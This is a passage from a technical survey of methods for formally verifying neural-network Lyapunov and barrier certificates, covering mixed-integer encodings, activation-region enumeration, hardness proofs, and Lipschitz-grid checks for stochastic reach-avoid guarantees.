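If β = 1, these inequalities force w = y and y ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. If β = 0, they force w = 0 and y ≤ 0, so it is off. Dai and colleagues use leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a constant below 1 instead of replacing them with zero, but the encoding works the same way.

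The solver first lets every β take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The relaxed inequalities imply w ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), the same upper line that α,β-CROWN uses for an unstable neuron. If the resulting bound is too weak, the solver picks a neuron with a fractional β and splits the problem into two, one with β = 0 and one with β = 1, so the search is branch-and-bound with neuron splitting. The solver also adds cuts, inequalities that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any solution in which every β is 0 or 1.

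The running example shows the search at work. Dai and colleagues (2021) require V to fall by a fixed fraction at each step. With a fraction of 10%, the system x(t+1) = x/2 and V(x) = |x|, the solver has to show that 0.9V(x) − V(x/2) is never negative between −1 and 1:

| Neurons fixed so far | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | branch on ReLU(x/2) |
| ReLU(x/2) on | −0.25 | branch on ReLU(−x/2) |
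| ReLU(x/2) on, ReLU(−x/2) off | 0 | proved |
| both on (only x = 0) | 0 | proved |

The case where ReLU(x/2) is off mirrors the last three rows, so the proof takes seven linear programs. The proof also covers the equilibrium, because the condition is not strict and the solver finds the exact minimum of zero. In practice, Dai and colleagues accept violations of about 10⁻⁶ to allow for rounding error.

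They trained their networks in two ways. One is the usual learner-verifier loop. The other fixes every β at its value in the worst counterexample, which leaves a problem with a closed-form solution. The training program can then differentiate the worst violation and reduce it directly. The table gives average times for the whole process on small boxes:

| System | State variables | Dynamics | Controller | V | Learner-verifier loop | Worst violation |
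|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 10, 10 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | over 5 days | 65.7 h |

The 12-variable result is limited because the proof applies only to a network that approximates the quadrotor's dynamics. Dai and colleagues report that V sometimes rose when they simulated the real equations, although the quadrotor still reached its target. A more accurate approximation would have needed a network too large for their solver. They name scalability as the method's biggest problem, since each neuron adds a binary variable.

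### Barrier functions, region by region

Mixed-integer linear programs require piecewise-affine dynamics. Checking regions one at a time removes this restriction, because only the certificate has to be affine. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, used this approach for systems with a free input u:

1. Divide the state space into boxes and use linear bounds to find those that may contain part of the boundary h = 0.
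2. In each of these boxes, use interval arithmetic to list the on-off patterns that might occur.
3. Use linear programs to discard patterns that do not occur on the boundary.
4. In each remaining region, and wherever regions meet, search for a boundary state at which no permitted input keeps the system inside the safe set.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why the last step has to include the places where regions meet. The system is dx₁/dt = x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂, and h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so the supposedly safe set is a diamond. At its top corner, (0, 1), the gradient on the right requires u ≤ −5 and the gradient on the left requires u ≥ 5. A suitable input exists inside either region, but no input satisfies both conditions at the corner. There the state moves upwards at speed 5 whatever u is, and leaves the diamond.

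Almost all the time goes into finding the regions:

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Boundary regions | Finding them | Checking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 64, 64 | 102 | 31 s | 0.5 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 619 s | 0.8 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 11,730 s | 18 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 32 per layer | 207,405 | 12,108 s | 1,798 s |

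With two layers of 64 neurons, the three-variable system had 64 times as many boundary regions as the two-variable system. Making both layers eight times as wide on the two-variable system multiplied the number of boundary regions by only 11. On two-layer Darboux networks, dReal and Z3 both finished with 10 neurons per layer, but neither finished within three hours with 16.

In 2026, Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, removed the need to check every combination of regions that meet. They consider systems without a free input, so f already includes the controller. Their theorem states that no trajectory leaves the set where h ≥ 0 if and only if

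c·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state in each region,

where c is the gradient of h in that region. Each region includes its own edges, so a corner has to pass the test for every region that meets there. Regions that touch the boundary only at a corner or along a lower-dimensional edge can be skipped. If ten regions meet at a point, the earlier method may have to check 1,023 combinations, while this one checks at most ten regions.

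The theorem also covers creases, where h has no gradient. Ren and colleagues criticise earlier work, including Hu and colleagues' method, for treating a ReLU neuron's slope at its switching point as if it were well defined.

The program finds one boundary state by bisecting a line between a state with h > 0 and another with h < 0. It then moves from region to region along the boundary, which reaches every relevant region only if the boundary is connected. In each region, an optimiser searches for a violation. If it finds none, dReal tries to prove the condition. For linear systems, a linear program decides whether the condition holds.

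Ren and colleagues verified 17 of their 24 candidates and refuted the other seven. The 2023 method verified only five, and even those proofs assume that the optimiser found the true minimum in every region, which ordinary nonlinear solvers do not guarantee. The new method was usually faster, but on one two-variable candidate it took 205 seconds and the old one took 198. Its running time also grows quickly with network size. On a six-variable system, the time rose from 348 seconds with two layers of 8 neurons to 31,113 seconds with two layers of 12.

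### Hyperlyve

Yarbrough and colleagues' tool Hyperlyve, from November 2026, checks Lyapunov functions. The conditions must hold throughout the domain, so the program has to visit every activation region, not only those on a boundary. It finds them by crossing facets, the flat faces that separate neighbouring regions:

1. Pick a state and record which first-layer neurons are on. Each neuron contributes one inequality, and together these describe the region.
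2. Discard the redundant inequalities. Each one that remains corresponds to a facet.
3. For each facet, flip every neuron that switches there, and use a linear program to find the largest ball that fits in the new region. If no ball fits, there is no region with that pattern.
4. Continue until no facet leads to a new pattern.
5. Repeat the procedure for the second layer inside each first-layer region, and so on through the network.

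First-layer regions never overlap, so processor cores can work on their interiors independently. Crossing facets also saves work within each region. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, regions have at most 2n facets on average, however many neurons the network has.

Testing whether V is positive requires checking only the corners of each region. An affine function on a bounded region is smallest at a corner, so if V is positive at every corner except the equilibrium, it is positive everywhere else. The equilibrium has to be a corner because a non-constant affine function cannot have its minimum in the interior of a region. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by fixing the first layer's constants at zero, so all its hyperplanes pass through the equilibrium. Dai and colleagues solve the same problem by adding a weighted sum of absolute values to their network.

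For the decrease condition, the program uses the constant gradient c. The rate of change of V is c·f(x), so only the dynamics need bounds. Take the earlier system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y with the hand-picked candidate V = |x| + |y|, which has four regions. Where x and y are both positive, the gradient is (1, 1) and the rate is

−x + xy − y.

For x and y up to 1.5, this expression is largest at a corner of the square because it is linear in each variable separately. It is 0 at the equilibrium and −1.5, −1.5 and −0.75 at the other corners, so the region passes, as do the other three quadrants. For x and y up to 10, the candidate fails because the rate at (10, 10) is +80. On that larger domain, Hyperlyve's learner-verifier loop produced valid networks with 73 regions on average.

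Most dynamics are less simple, so Hyperlyve computes a linear upper bound on the rate over a box that encloses the region. If the region is slanted, the box can be much larger than the region. For example, if the region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the bound is x + y − 1.5, the bound reaches 0.5 on the enclosing square but only −0.5 on the triangle. Hyperlyve therefore uses a small linear program to maximise the bound over the region itself, and splits the box only if the maximum is still not negative.

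Yarbrough and colleagues argue that it is enough for V to decrease in the interior of every region, because a smooth system cannot circulate forever along the straight creases where regions meet. This argument fails with four or more state variables, since a crease can then contain a flat two-dimensional piece on which V is constant, and a smooth closed orbit fits inside such a piece. The implementation avoids the problem because its linear programs include the boundary of each region. A trajectory leaving a crease enters one of the adjoining regions, where V falls at the rate already proved. The guarantee excludes only a tiny neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

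### Hardness results

Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, and a short construction shows why. Take a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each, and represent its true-or-false variables by numbers x_i between 0 and 1. Define

P(x) = sum of min(x_i, 1 − x_i) + sum of ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

with one term of the second sum for each clause. Here a, b and c stand for the clause's three terms, each of which is some x_i or 1 − x_i. The first sum is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1, and the second then is zero only if every clause is true. P is therefore positive everywhere if and only if the formula has no solution. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute P, so a fast method for proving positivity would also solve this classic NP-complete problem.

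In the other direction, a counterexample to positivity is always easy to check. Froese and colleagues note that each region of a ReLU network has a description of moderate length, so its corners do too. Yarbrough and colleagues conclude that testing positivity for a Lyapunov function is coNP-complete. Their proof combines the hard question of whether V is positive away from the equilibrium with the easy check that V(0) = 0. This step is not valid in general, because the hard cases might all fail the easy check. Replacing each constant 1 in P with an extra variable t, and adding penalties for any x_i outside the range from 0 to t, closes the gap. The new function is zero at the origin, and positive everywhere else exactly when the formula has no solution.

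Their second theorem states that checking the decrease condition is also coNP-complete, this time because of the dynamics. In a region where the gradient is (1, …, 1), the rate is the sum of the components of f. If f is quadratic, this sum can be any quadratic function, and deciding whether such a function reaches zero on a polytope is NP-complete. The written proof constructs only this region and does not show that the candidate passes in all its other regions. The argument needs this because a violation in any other region would make the candidate fail, whatever the quadratic function does.

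The theorem also needs a stronger assumption about the dynamics. A problem is in coNP only if every invalid candidate has a short counterexample that a computer can check quickly. This is true for quadratic dynamics with rational coefficients, but Yarbrough and colleagues assume only that f is continuously differentiable. If f contains a sine, testing whether the rate is exactly zero at a state may be impossible with any fixed number of digits. With polynomials of degree four, the rate can encode whether a system of quadratic equations has a real solution, and nobody knows whether that problem is in NP. Allowing a small error δ, as dReal does, avoids these difficulties.

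Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard. Approximating its Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard if the network has at least two hidden layers.

### Predicted and measured region counts

Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of regions for random weights is far below the worst case: at most (Tm)ⁿ/n! regions per unit of volume, where m is the total number of neurons and T is a constant that depends on the gradients and biases. Yarbrough and colleagues use the simpler estimate mⁿ/n!. Their own region counts allow a test of it:

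| Network | State or input variables n | Neurons m | mⁿ/n! | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 2 | 1,064 | 566,048 | 280,217 |
| Lyapunov function, Lorenz system | 3 | 48 | 18,432 | 8,222 |
| Stanford Bunny, a 3D shape | 3 | 48 | 18,432 | 31,168 |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 20 billion | 39,835 |
| Lyapunov function, epidemic model | 6 | 24 | 265,421 | 284 |
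| Rejoin, aerospace control | 8 | 512 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,370,164 |

The estimate is within a factor of about two for two and three variables, and the Bunny network exceeds it. For eight variables it is about 18 billion times too high. Leaving out T matters little in low dimensions, but with n = 8, using T = 0.05 instead of 1 would lower the estimate by a factor of 26 billion. The estimate also leaves out the size of the domain, which matters because many neurons may not switch inside it.

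Lyapunov networks can also fall below the estimate because the lines where their ReLUs switch may all pass through the equilibrium. Eight such lines cut the plane into only 16 regions, compared with 37 for eight lines in general position.

Hanin and Rolnick also found that region counts changed little during training. They counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space of image classifiers, so the result is weak evidence for certificates with eight or ten variables.

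Hyperlyve found the 6.4 million Rejoin regions in 940 seconds on a 64-core processor, while the other enumeration tools, RPM and Relucent, timed out after an hour. This tested only enumeration, since Rejoin is not a Lyapunov function. The paper's headline speed-up of more than 150 times comes from ACAS Xu, where Hyperlyve took 8 seconds, RPM 350 and Relucent 1,212. The other tools were faster on some networks with a few hundred regions.

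### Comparisons with other verifiers

Yarbrough and colleagues ran complete synthesis, including training, with Hyperlyve, Fossil (using dReal), LyZNet and Li and colleagues' two-stage method. These are some of the average times, with a limit of one hour:

| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, small domain | 2 | 11.6 s | 225 s | 410 s | 8.3 s |
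| Polynomial system, large domain | 2 | timeout | 175 s | timeout | 19 s |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | timeout | timeout | no valid result | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model | 3 | 2.6 s | 150 s | not run | 7.0 s |
| Epidemic model | 7 | 642 s | not run | not run | 13 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 s |

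The comparison has several weaknesses. Hyperlyve's developers chose the systems and ran the other tools themselves. The networks also differed in size. Hyperlyve used two or three layers of 8 to 24 neurons, Fossil used a single layer of 5 to 10, and Li and colleagues' method used two layers of 40 or 64. The average times include only the runs that succeeded.

The tools also prove different statements. Hyperlyve and Fossil certify the whole domain they are given, while LyZNet and the method of Li et al. search for a region of attraction inside it. The method of Li et al. cannot handle the epidemic models, whose equilibrium lies at a corner of the domain.

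A second experiment removes the differences in training and network size. Yarbrough and colleagues gave identical networks to Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition. The other two tools checked the whole domain as one problem:

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
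| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | timeout | timeout | 143 s |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 140 s | timeout | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 21.8 s | timeout | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | timeout | timeout | 3.2 to 3.3 s |

This is better evidence that enumerating regions is worthwhile, at least for small ReLU networks. The comparison still favours Hyperlyve, because all three tools had to prove the condition to within a millionth of the equilibrium, where margins are very small. Users of α,β-CROWN usually exclude a much larger neighbourhood around the equilibrium and, in continuous time, choose smooth networks.

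Hyperlyve's advantage was also large for candidates that were almost valid. On a late candidate for the robot arm, with one violating region, it found the counterexample in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds and Vibecheck ran out of time. On an early candidate, all three found a first counterexample in under three seconds. Hyperlyve went on to find 545 in 136 seconds, which gives the learner more states to train on.

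Checking time still depends heavily on the dynamics. The robot arm's synthesis runs produced about 3,000 regions on average, compared with 11,000 for the Lorenz system, but checking the arm took 12 times as long. The arm's controller has four layers of 64 tanh neurons, and its equations of motion include a matrix inverse. Both are part of the dynamics f, so dividing V into affine pieces does not simplify them.

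The ten-variable epidemic model is easier than its size suggests. Its variables are infection levels between 0 and 1, and when the disease dies out in the linearised model, some weighted sum of these levels is already a Lyapunov function. The networks had only eight neurons per layer, so the first layer could create at most 256 regions, whatever the number of variables. The final networks had 107 regions on average. Networks this small work only because infection levels cannot be negative. With ten variables, eight first-layer neurons and no bias terms, V is zero on a subspace of at least two dimensions through the equilibrium, so it could not be positive on a domain that surrounds it.

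Even a few regions can take a lot of computation in higher dimensions, because the positivity test checks their corners. A box-shaped region has 1,024 corners with ten variables and about a billion with 30. Linear programs can find the minimum of V without listing corners, and Yarbrough and colleagues expect them to become the better way to find facets too as the state dimension grows.

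## Certificates for random systems checked on a Lipschitz grid

Checking a condition on a grid takes one ordinary pass through the network per cell. Each pass is fast even with hundreds of neurons, but the number of cells makes the full check slow.

Grids are common for random systems, where the decrease condition contains an average over all possible disturbances. If the certificate is a neural network, this average generally has no formula, but a program can bound it one state at a time.

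### The grid rule

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y. Take a cell with centre c, and let its radius r be the largest distance from c to any state in the cell. Everywhere in the cell,

F(x) ≥ F(c) − Lr.

If F(c) > Lr, then F is positive throughout the cell. If F(c) ≤ 0, the centre is a counterexample. If F(c) lies between 0 and Lr, the program has to try smaller cells.

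In the running example, x halves at every step, V(x) = |x|, and F(x) = V(x) − V(x/2) has to be positive for 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. V(x) changes by at most 1 per unit of x and V(x/2) by at most 0.5, so L = 1.5 is a valid Lipschitz constant for F. With a spacing of 0.05, each cell has radius 0.025, and F has to exceed 1.5 × 0.025 = 0.0375 at every centre. F is smallest at the centres nearest zero, ±0.125, where it is 0.0625, so all the cells pass. The check takes 36 evaluations, 18 on each side of zero.

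The true Lipschitz constant of F is only 0.5, because V(x) and V(x/2) rise together and partly cancel. With L = 0.5, a single cell on each side would be enough, because the value of F at the centre, 0.55, is 0.275, which exceeds Lr = 0.225.

In the n-variable example, V is the largest of the |x_i|. If distance also means the largest difference in any coordinate, L is still 1.5 and the same spacing works. The box from −1 to 1 contains 40ⁿ cells, of which 4ⁿ lie in the excluded centre, so the program has to check

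40ⁿ − 4ⁿ

cells. That is 1,584 for two variables, 63,936 for three and about 4.1 billion for six.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* applies the rule to systems of the form x(t+1) = f(x, π(x), w), where w is a random disturbance with a known distribution. The aim is to prove that from every starting state, the system reaches a target set with probability at least p without first entering an unsafe set. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V that meets four conditions:

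- V is never negative.
- V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target where V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V at the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.9, V must be at least 10 at the unsafe states. Suppose the system starts with V = 1 and stops on reaching either the target or a state where V is at least 10. The expected value of V never rises, so it is at most 1 when the system stops. If the system reached a state where V is at least 10 with probability above 10%, that outcome alone would raise the expected value above 1. The probability of reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most 10%.

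The fixed decrease ε rules out the remaining possibility, that the system stays between the two sets forever. V starts at 1 or less, decreases by at least ε per step on average and cannot go below zero, so the system stops after at most 1/ε steps on average.

Random disturbances usually make it impossible to prove that no trajectory leaves a level set of V, so Žikelić and colleagues use the ratio between the unsafe and starting levels to bound the probability that a trajectory reaches the unsafe level. They cannot prove p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because the required ratio, 1/(1 − p), would be infinite.

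### Checking the conditions

The first condition holds by construction because the network's last activation function has only positive outputs. The verifier checks the second and third by bounding V over each relevant cell with interval arithmetic. It uses Lipschitz constants only for the decrease condition.

Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. The grid has mesh τ, meaning that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from a grid point to a state at distance τ has these effects:

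1. The controller's output changes by at most L_π τ, so the state and the input together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ.
2. The next state changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, whatever the disturbance.
3. V at the next state changes by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ.
4. V at the current state changes by at most L_V τ.

The last two changes add up to Kτ, where

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

So it is enough for the expected value of V to fall by more than Kτ at each grid point. The verifier skips points whose neighbouring cells all lie in the target or have V above 1/(1 − p).

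Even moderate Lipschitz constants require a fine grid. If L_V = 5, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 4, then K is 42.5, and a certificate whose expected value falls by 0.1 per step needs a mesh below 0.0024. A square of side 2 then needs about 720,000 cells. Distance is the sum of the differences in all coordinates, so cells must be narrower in higher dimensions, and a four-dimensional box of side 2 would need about 8 trillion.

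Bounding the expected value at each grid point requires a second grid, over the disturbance. The program divides the possible disturbances into cells, finds an upper bound on V at the next state for each cell, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. For example, let x(t+1) = x/2 + w, where w is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and let V(x) = |x|. From x = 0.4, the true expected value is 0.2. A single cell gives an upper bound of 0.3, while four equal cells give bounds of 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, which average 0.225.

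This works directly if the disturbance is bounded. If it is unbounded but consists of independent components, a change of variables makes each component uniform between 0 and 1. Either way, the number of noise cells grows exponentially with the number of noise variables, and the computation needed at every grid point grows in proportion.

### The three tasks

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with two state variables. They compared it with an earlier type of supermartingale that certifies only that the system reaches its target. For this baseline, they trained the function without any safety condition, then calculated the safety probability from its values on the unsafe set.

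| Task | State variables | Baseline | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with limited input | 2 | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | failed | 90.4% |

These are the highest probabilities that the program proved within three hours. They are lower bounds, so the controllers may actually be much safer.

The controller and the certificate each had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. Counting the controller and both copies of V, verification involved 768 neurons, compared with 112 for Yang and colleagues' pendulum. The grid handled these larger networks, but only for systems with at most two state variables.

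The learner-verifier loop can also repair a poor controller. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues gave the controllers only 20 rounds of initial reinforcement learning instead of 100. The loop failed on all three tasks when it could train only the certificate. When it could also adjust the controller, it proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

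After a successful run, the program can sometimes raise the proved probability by rescaling V so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum over the starting states is 1. Suppose V has a minimum of 0.2, a maximum of 1 over the starting states and values of at least 10 at the unsafe states. The rescaled function is at least 9.8/0.8 = 12.25 at the unsafe states, which raises the proved probability from 90% to 91.8%. If V is higher than 1/(1 − p) throughout the unsafe set, the published formula uses the higher value. This is valid only if the verifier has also checked the decrease condition up to that level, which the original check does not require.

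The theorem also assumes that the system never leaves the domain. The equations given for the linear system do not ensure this, because an input of 1 can move a state from the right-hand edge to more than 0.4 outside the domain. The proof therefore depends on the simulator keeping states inside the domain, or on a separate check that the controller keeps them there.

### Why the Lipschitz constant is usually too large

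Because a deep network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, Žikelić and colleagues use an upper bound that is quick to compute. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix A, which can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of ‖A‖, the norm of A. When distance is the sum of absolute differences over coordinates, ‖A‖ is the largest column sum of absolute values in A. ReLU and tanh never increase differences, so the product of the layers' norms is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

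The product of the layer norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant even for V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The first layer has weights 1 and −1 and norm 2, and the second has weights 1 and 1 and norm 1, so the product is 2. The true constant is 1, because only one neuron is on at any state other than zero. A verifier using this product would have L = 2 + 1 = 3 for F in the running example. F would then have to exceed 0.075 at the innermost centres, but it is only 0.0625 there, so the check fails on the grid with spacing 0.05. Halving the spacing fixes this but requires twice as many cells with one variable and 64 times as many with six.

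Larger networks make the overestimate worse. A wide layer can contain many small weights whose effects mostly cancel, but the norm adds their absolute values. With more layers, the errors multiply, since the product covers the case where every layer receives the kind of difference it stretches most. If three layers each add a factor of 2 to the overestimate, the product is 8 times too large, and the grid needs 64 times as many cells in two dimensions and 262,144 times as many in six. K also contains the product of L_V and L_π, so an error in one network's constant multiplies the error in the other's.

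Even an exact Lipschitz constant would be a problem for probabilities near 1. V has to rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe ones. If the shortest distance between the two sets is d, then, as Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, point out,

L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1)/d.

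The numerator is 9 for p = 0.9 and 999,999 for p = 0.999999. The margin does not grow with it, because V is at most 1 at a starting state and never negative, so its expected value can fall by at most 1 there. The mesh therefore has to be finer than 1/L_V. In the linear system above, d is 1.15 and the domain is a square of side 3, so proving p = 0.999999 on a uniform grid would take at least 6.8 trillion cells.

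### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent W = log V instead of V. The conditions become:

- W ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- W ≥ log(1/(1 − p)) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever W is below that level, log E[exp(W at the next step)] ≤ W − ε, where E denotes the expected value.

For p = 0.999999, the network now has to rise from 0 to 13.8 instead of from 1 to a million. If W satisfies these conditions, exp(W) is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the guarantee is the same.

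The logarithm also improves the check at each grid point. An error of τK in W multiplies V by at most exp(τK), so the allowance for error is proportional to V. With an ordinary certificate, the allowance is the same absolute amount everywhere, even though V may be a million at one state and 1 at another.

For example, suppose that p = 0.9999, W has Lipschitz constant K = 20, and the mesh is 0.001. Suppose also that W = 5 at some grid point, so V is about 148.4. V can be up to 10,000 times as steep as W, so a check based on the Lipschitz constant of V subtracts an allowance of 200. The expected value would have to be below −51.6, which is impossible. The logarithmic check requires an expected value below 148.4 × exp(−0.02) = 145.5, which is 2% lower than V. To accept an expected value of 145.5, the first check would need a mesh 68 times finer, or about 4,600 times as many cells in two dimensions.

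The logarithmic decrease condition is harder to satisfy than a simple decrease in the expected value of W. If W is equally likely to be 0 or 2 at the next step, its average is 1, but log E[exp(W)] is 1.43. The condition therefore gives more weight to occasional large increases, which is necessary because the probability bound depends on how often V becomes large.

### Better Lipschitz constants

Badings and colleagues also reduce the overestimate in L itself. They use two techniques, which they illustrate with a network of two ReLU neurons:

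output = ReLU(4x − y) + 2 ReLU(−x + y).

The first layer's columns have absolute sums of 5 and 2, and the second layer's largest weight is 2, so the usual product is 5 × 2 = 10.

The first technique weights the hidden neurons by their effect on the output. The first neuron has half the effect of the second, so a change in it counts half as much. The first column then contributes 4/2 + 1 = 3 instead of 5, and the product falls to 3 × 2 = 6. The program calculates the weights for every layer in one pass from the output to the input, and Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights gives a smaller product.

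The second technique uses the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 term is linear, so for that term the program can multiply the weight matrices before taking absolute values, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. Here the combined matrix is (2, 1), with norm 2. Averaging this with the previous bound gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4. This is the true Lipschitz constant, because the output is 4x − y wherever only the first neuron is on.

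In the running example, the two halves give 0 and 2, so the Lipschitz constant of V comes out as exactly 1. This brings L back to 1.5, so the original 36 cells are enough.

The calculation takes 0.2 seconds the first time and 0.0002 seconds once the program has compiled it. Speed matters because the networks change in every round of the loop. LipBaB, which searches for the exact constant, took half a second to return a first bound, and that bound was on average 40% larger than the one Badings and colleagues computed. LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a smaller bound than theirs, while an entire round of verification took only about 20 seconds.

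### Results up to 99.9999%

Badings and colleagues tested the two improvements separately and together, using controllers and certificates with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Their verifier also refines the grid locally. It splits a failed cell only if the grid point does not already prove the candidate invalid, and the size of the failure determines how finely it splits the cell.

The table shows the highest probability for which at least eight of ten runs finished within 30 minutes, with the average time for that probability:

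| Task | State variables | Both | Logarithm only | Better constants only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999%, 42 s | 99.9999%, 51 s | 99.99%, 545 s | 99.9%, 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999%, 175 s | 99%, 668 s | none | none |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999%, 137 s | 99.9999%, 218 s | 90%, 191 s | 80%, 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999%, 137 s | 99.9999%, 227 s | 99%, 391 s | 80%, 252 s |
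| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999%, 454 s | 99.9999%, 1,197 s | 90%, 1,208 s | none at 90% or above |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99%, 400 s | none | none | none |

The logarithm accounts for most of the improvement at high probabilities, as expected from the bound on L_V. The better constants matter most on the harder layout and the planar robot, where the logarithm alone was not enough. With both, requiring a higher probability adds little time. The linear system took 47 seconds at 80% and 42 seconds at 99.9999%.

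Extra state variables still require a lot of computation. On a task with four state variables, the method proved probabilities of up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

The results also depend on how the initial controller was trained. For the results in the table, Badings and colleagues penalised large Lipschitz constants from the beginning. When they started from controllers trained without this penalty, using four standard reinforcement learning algorithms, the loop still proved a probability of 99.9999% in most cases, but no single choice of settings worked for every task.

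### Bounds on second and third derivatives

A designer can fix a network's Lipschitz constant before training instead of estimating it afterwards. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) build each layer so that it can't increase distances, then scale the network to have the Lipschitz constant they want. In principle, this is only a mild restriction on a Lyapunov function V, because V remains valid when multiplied by a positive constant. But fixing the constant doesn't by itself make the check easier, because scaling V down also reduces the margin.

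The construction also gives simple bounds on higher derivatives. For two of the three layer designs that Wei and colleagues consider, the bound on second derivatives is proportional to the number of hidden layers, and the bound on third derivatives grows roughly with its square. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee, and in tests on randomly initialised networks, their second-derivative bound grew much faster with depth.

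A verifier can use a second-derivative bound H to improve the grid rule. In one variable, for a cell with centre c and radius r,

F(x) ≥ F(c) − |F′(c)|r − Hr²/2.

The second term uses the slope at the centre, whereas the ordinary rule assumes the steepest slope anywhere in the domain. Suppose F(c) = 0.05, F′(c) = 0.5, L = 3, H = 4 and r = 0.05. The ordinary rule gives a lower bound of −0.10, and the new one gives 0.02, so the cell passes. A bound on the third derivative allows a further refinement that also uses the second derivative at the centre.

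Wei and colleagues take the best of these bounds for each box and split any box that still fails, so their method combines discretisation with branch-and-bound. The decrease condition needs a specially derived bound because the ReLU controller and the limits on its output make F non-differentiable at some points.

Their systems run in continuous time. The disturbances are bounded rather than random, so V has to decrease for every permitted disturbance. The resulting guarantee is that trajectories enter a small region around the equilibrium and stay there. For a Lyapunov network with one hidden layer of 128 tanh neurons, checking the decrease condition took these times:

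| System | State variables | New method, GPU | New method, CPU | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 0.8 s | about 989 s, with two timeouts in four runs |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s | 1.5 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | 1.7 s | about 107 s, with three timeouts in four runs |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 s | 89 s | over 4 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 506 s | 1.9 h | over 6 h |
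| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | over 12 h | over 12 h |

The CPU times show that the bounds help even without a GPU. The arm is the largest system, but its domain is small and the disturbance is a vertical force of at most 0.025 newtons. The sideways wind changes the quadrotor's acceleration by at most 0.003 m/s².

α,β-CROWN finished this check only for the pendulum, in 4.4 seconds. It produced invalid numbers on four of the other systems and stopped with an internal error on the arm. Those are software failures, so they do not show whether its bounds would have been tight enough. It did prove that V is positive for all six systems, in 14 seconds for the quadrotor and 11 for the arm. The new method took 0.8 and 9 seconds.

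Going from one hidden layer to three raised the GPU time for the cart-pole, which has four state variables, from 13 to 78 seconds, but hardly changed the time for the pendulum, which has two.

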